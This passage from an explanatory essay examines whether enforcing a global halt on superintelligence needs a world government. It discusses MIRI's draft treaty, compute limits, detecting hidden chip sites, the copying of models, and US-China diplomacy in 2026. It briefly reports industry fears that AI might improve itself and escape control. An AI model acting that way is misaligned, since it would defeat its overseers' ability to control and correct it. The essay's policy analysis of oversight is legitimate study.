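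Restrictions become harder to enforce as AI requires less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take 10²² in about four years, and anyone could then reach it without approval. In December 2025 MIRI suggested that the computation needed to match existing models might fall by as much as a factor of sixty a year, in which case the same drop would take little more than a year. The draft therefore bans research as well as large training runs, because without a research ban governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

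Hidden chips are also harder to find when there are fewer of them. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious about finding even the largest sites.

Small sites would matter less if nobody could combine them. A hundred secret sites with sixteen chips each would cost about $50 million, a trivial sum for a great power. If they worked together perfectly, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week. Slow connections between the sites would make it take longer, and the draft prohibits research on overcoming this problem. A model trained with that much computation would not be especially dangerous with 2025 methods, but it could become so if the methods kept improving.

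Models are also easy to copy. Inspectors can weigh a country's plutonium and compare the result with its records, but a government could promise to delete a model and keep a copy on a few hard drives. A halt is therefore much easier to enforce before someone trains a dangerous model than afterward, when inspectors would have to control every computer able to run it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much by themselves. Companies have released far more capable models since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules than the draft's on how people use existing models.

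AI also has enormous civilian value, so the draft treaty lets countries keep their chips. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but it also lets a country that breaks it resume AI development sooner. If governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A government that still had its chips could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Keeping the chips in a few known places would let rivals find and disable them quickly, but the treaty would then depend on rivals being willing to attack.

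An agreement to restrain advanced AI could survive some cheating if superintelligence would not give its owner a decisive lead, because other countries could respond to a violation by catching up. If superintelligence would give such a lead, they would have to stop every serious attempt before it succeeded.

### A world government, a treaty or neither

Nora Belrose thought enforcing a global AI pause would very likely require global governance, and she opposed a pause partly for that reason. The argument is strongest if AI keeps getting cheaper to build. An authority needs most of the powers of a government if it has to search millions of ordinary computers in every country, for decades, and act within days of finding something. Craig's reasoning about Deudney's union implies that such an authority would effectively be a world state.

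MIRI's researchers think a treaty among states could be enough if governments act soon. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it when it was written. *The Coalition* compares the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Hitler, and the one between China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. On this view, the United States and China would cooperate because each would see superintelligence as a greater threat than the other country.

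The comparison shows that bitter rivals can cooperate, but two differences weaken it. Stalin joined the alliance after Germany had invaded his country, whereas superintelligence has not attacked anyone, and if it ever did, it might be too late to form a coalition. The threat in those wars was also an enemy state, whereas each member of a coalition against superintelligence might be tempted to build it. MIRI acknowledges that people might not see the threat as clear or external, but expects the threat to become clearer with time.

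MIRI's account of a plausible future illustrates how difficult restraint could be. In it, one government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has serious doubts about its safety. If both were certain, they would need little enforcement because neither would want to build it, and if neither was worried, there would be no treaty. Enforcement matters most between these extremes, when one government considers superintelligence a deadly threat and the other still thinks it might gain from building it.

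A third group doubts that either a world government or a conventional treaty would work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, argues that traditional arms control does not suit general AI that matches human abilities. It suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. According to *The Coalition*, the policy researcher Helen Toner has described how hard it is to keep dangerous AI from spreading while the most advanced models keep improving. MIRI agrees and concludes that governments should halt that improvement. Someone who thinks governments never will could accept the same facts and conclude that they should prepare for a world with superintelligence.

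Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty might fail. A government that suspected a secret project might decide that it was safer to build its own superintelligence than to trust the treaty. This could happen even if nobody had cheated, so inspectors would have to reassure governments as well as catch violators.

### The politics in late 2026

The US government opposes global control of AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the UN General Assembly on September 22, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle the growth of something he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l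 regulation on AI* (2026). He said the United States would watch AI closely through its own Justice Department.

Other speakers wanted more cooperation. Guterres warned the same day that people were handing power to machines and called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. He also said the leading countries must share information about new dangers. Brazil's President Lula called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

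Some of the pressure came from the industry itself. Xinhua reports that several American AI leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, fearing that AI might begin to improve itself and escape control. According to MIRI, more than a thousand employees joined the calls for a possible slowdown. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies also asked the United Nations that week to set controls on the technology. These statements make it harder to dismiss the danger as an outsider's worry, but American companies cannot bind Chinese ones to a coordinated slowdown.

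China has been more favorable to international oversight, at least in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to it within the United Nations. In July China gave a UN meeting a position paper on governing cyberspace in the age of AI. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presented the paper as a call for equal sovereignty. Equal sovereignty would not fit well with MIRI's draft, in which two countries would govern AI for everyone else. It is also much easier for China to support oversight in general than to let American inspectors into its data centers.

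Trump and China's President Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". In both versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Both presidents had rejected the calls to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

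Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on November 11 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of a dialogue on AI between the two countries. The dialogue looks more like an early great-power concert than a step toward a world authority. It also overlaps with MIRI's plan, which recommends AI hotlines that the two governments could set up immediately. Under that plan, the countries would next tell each other about their largest data centers and give advance notice of major training runs, and limits would come only after that.

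### Does enforcement need a power above every state?

Premise 4 of the original argument was that enforcement against a great power needs a power superior to every state. For AI, this is not logically necessary. China could wreck an American data center without being stronger than the United States, and the United States could cut off China's supply of advanced chip-making machines without ruling China. Hobbes's point that even the weakest person can kill the strongest also applies to states that depend on a few large, fragile data centers.

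Rivals can enforce a ban on each other only if they can discover a forbidden project before it succeeds, stop it, and convince a potential cheat beforehand that they would take the risk of stopping it. A world government could meet these conditions, but so could two hostile states that watched each other closely enough.

Premise 4 is much closer to true if dangerous AI no longer needs large data centers. Bombing the known sites would then achieve little, and someone would have to police ordinary buildings all over the United States and China. Neither country could do that inside the other by force. They would have to admit foreign inspectors almost everywhere, or some authority would have to be strong enough to make them. Even a world state might fail, since its police would have just as much trouble finding a small group of chips.

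An agreement like MIRI's would also affect countries very differently. Countries like India and France would be under a council that could change the rules without their consent and punish them for violations. For them, it would be close to a world government, but only for one technology. The United States and China would have no authority above them and would keep the agreement only while each feared the other's response or superintelligence itself.

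The great powers could in principle restrain each other without a single authority over them, but they may not be able to do so yet. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centers within weeks and watch the main chip factories. They could not yet monitor chips remotely with much confidence. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that secure devices for this need another two to five years of development, so inspectors would have to work on site until then. Nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably find small secret sites or forbidden research.

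The political obstacles are greater still. Scher and colleagues say that governments lack the will to adopt their treaty, and the September summit produced talks but no limits on AI. A world government would meet even stronger resistance, because a president who calls international regulation a globalist scheme is unlikely to accept a ruler above the United States. Delay also makes any agreement harder to enforce, because as AI improves and chips spread, inspectors will have more places to search and less time to detect cheating.
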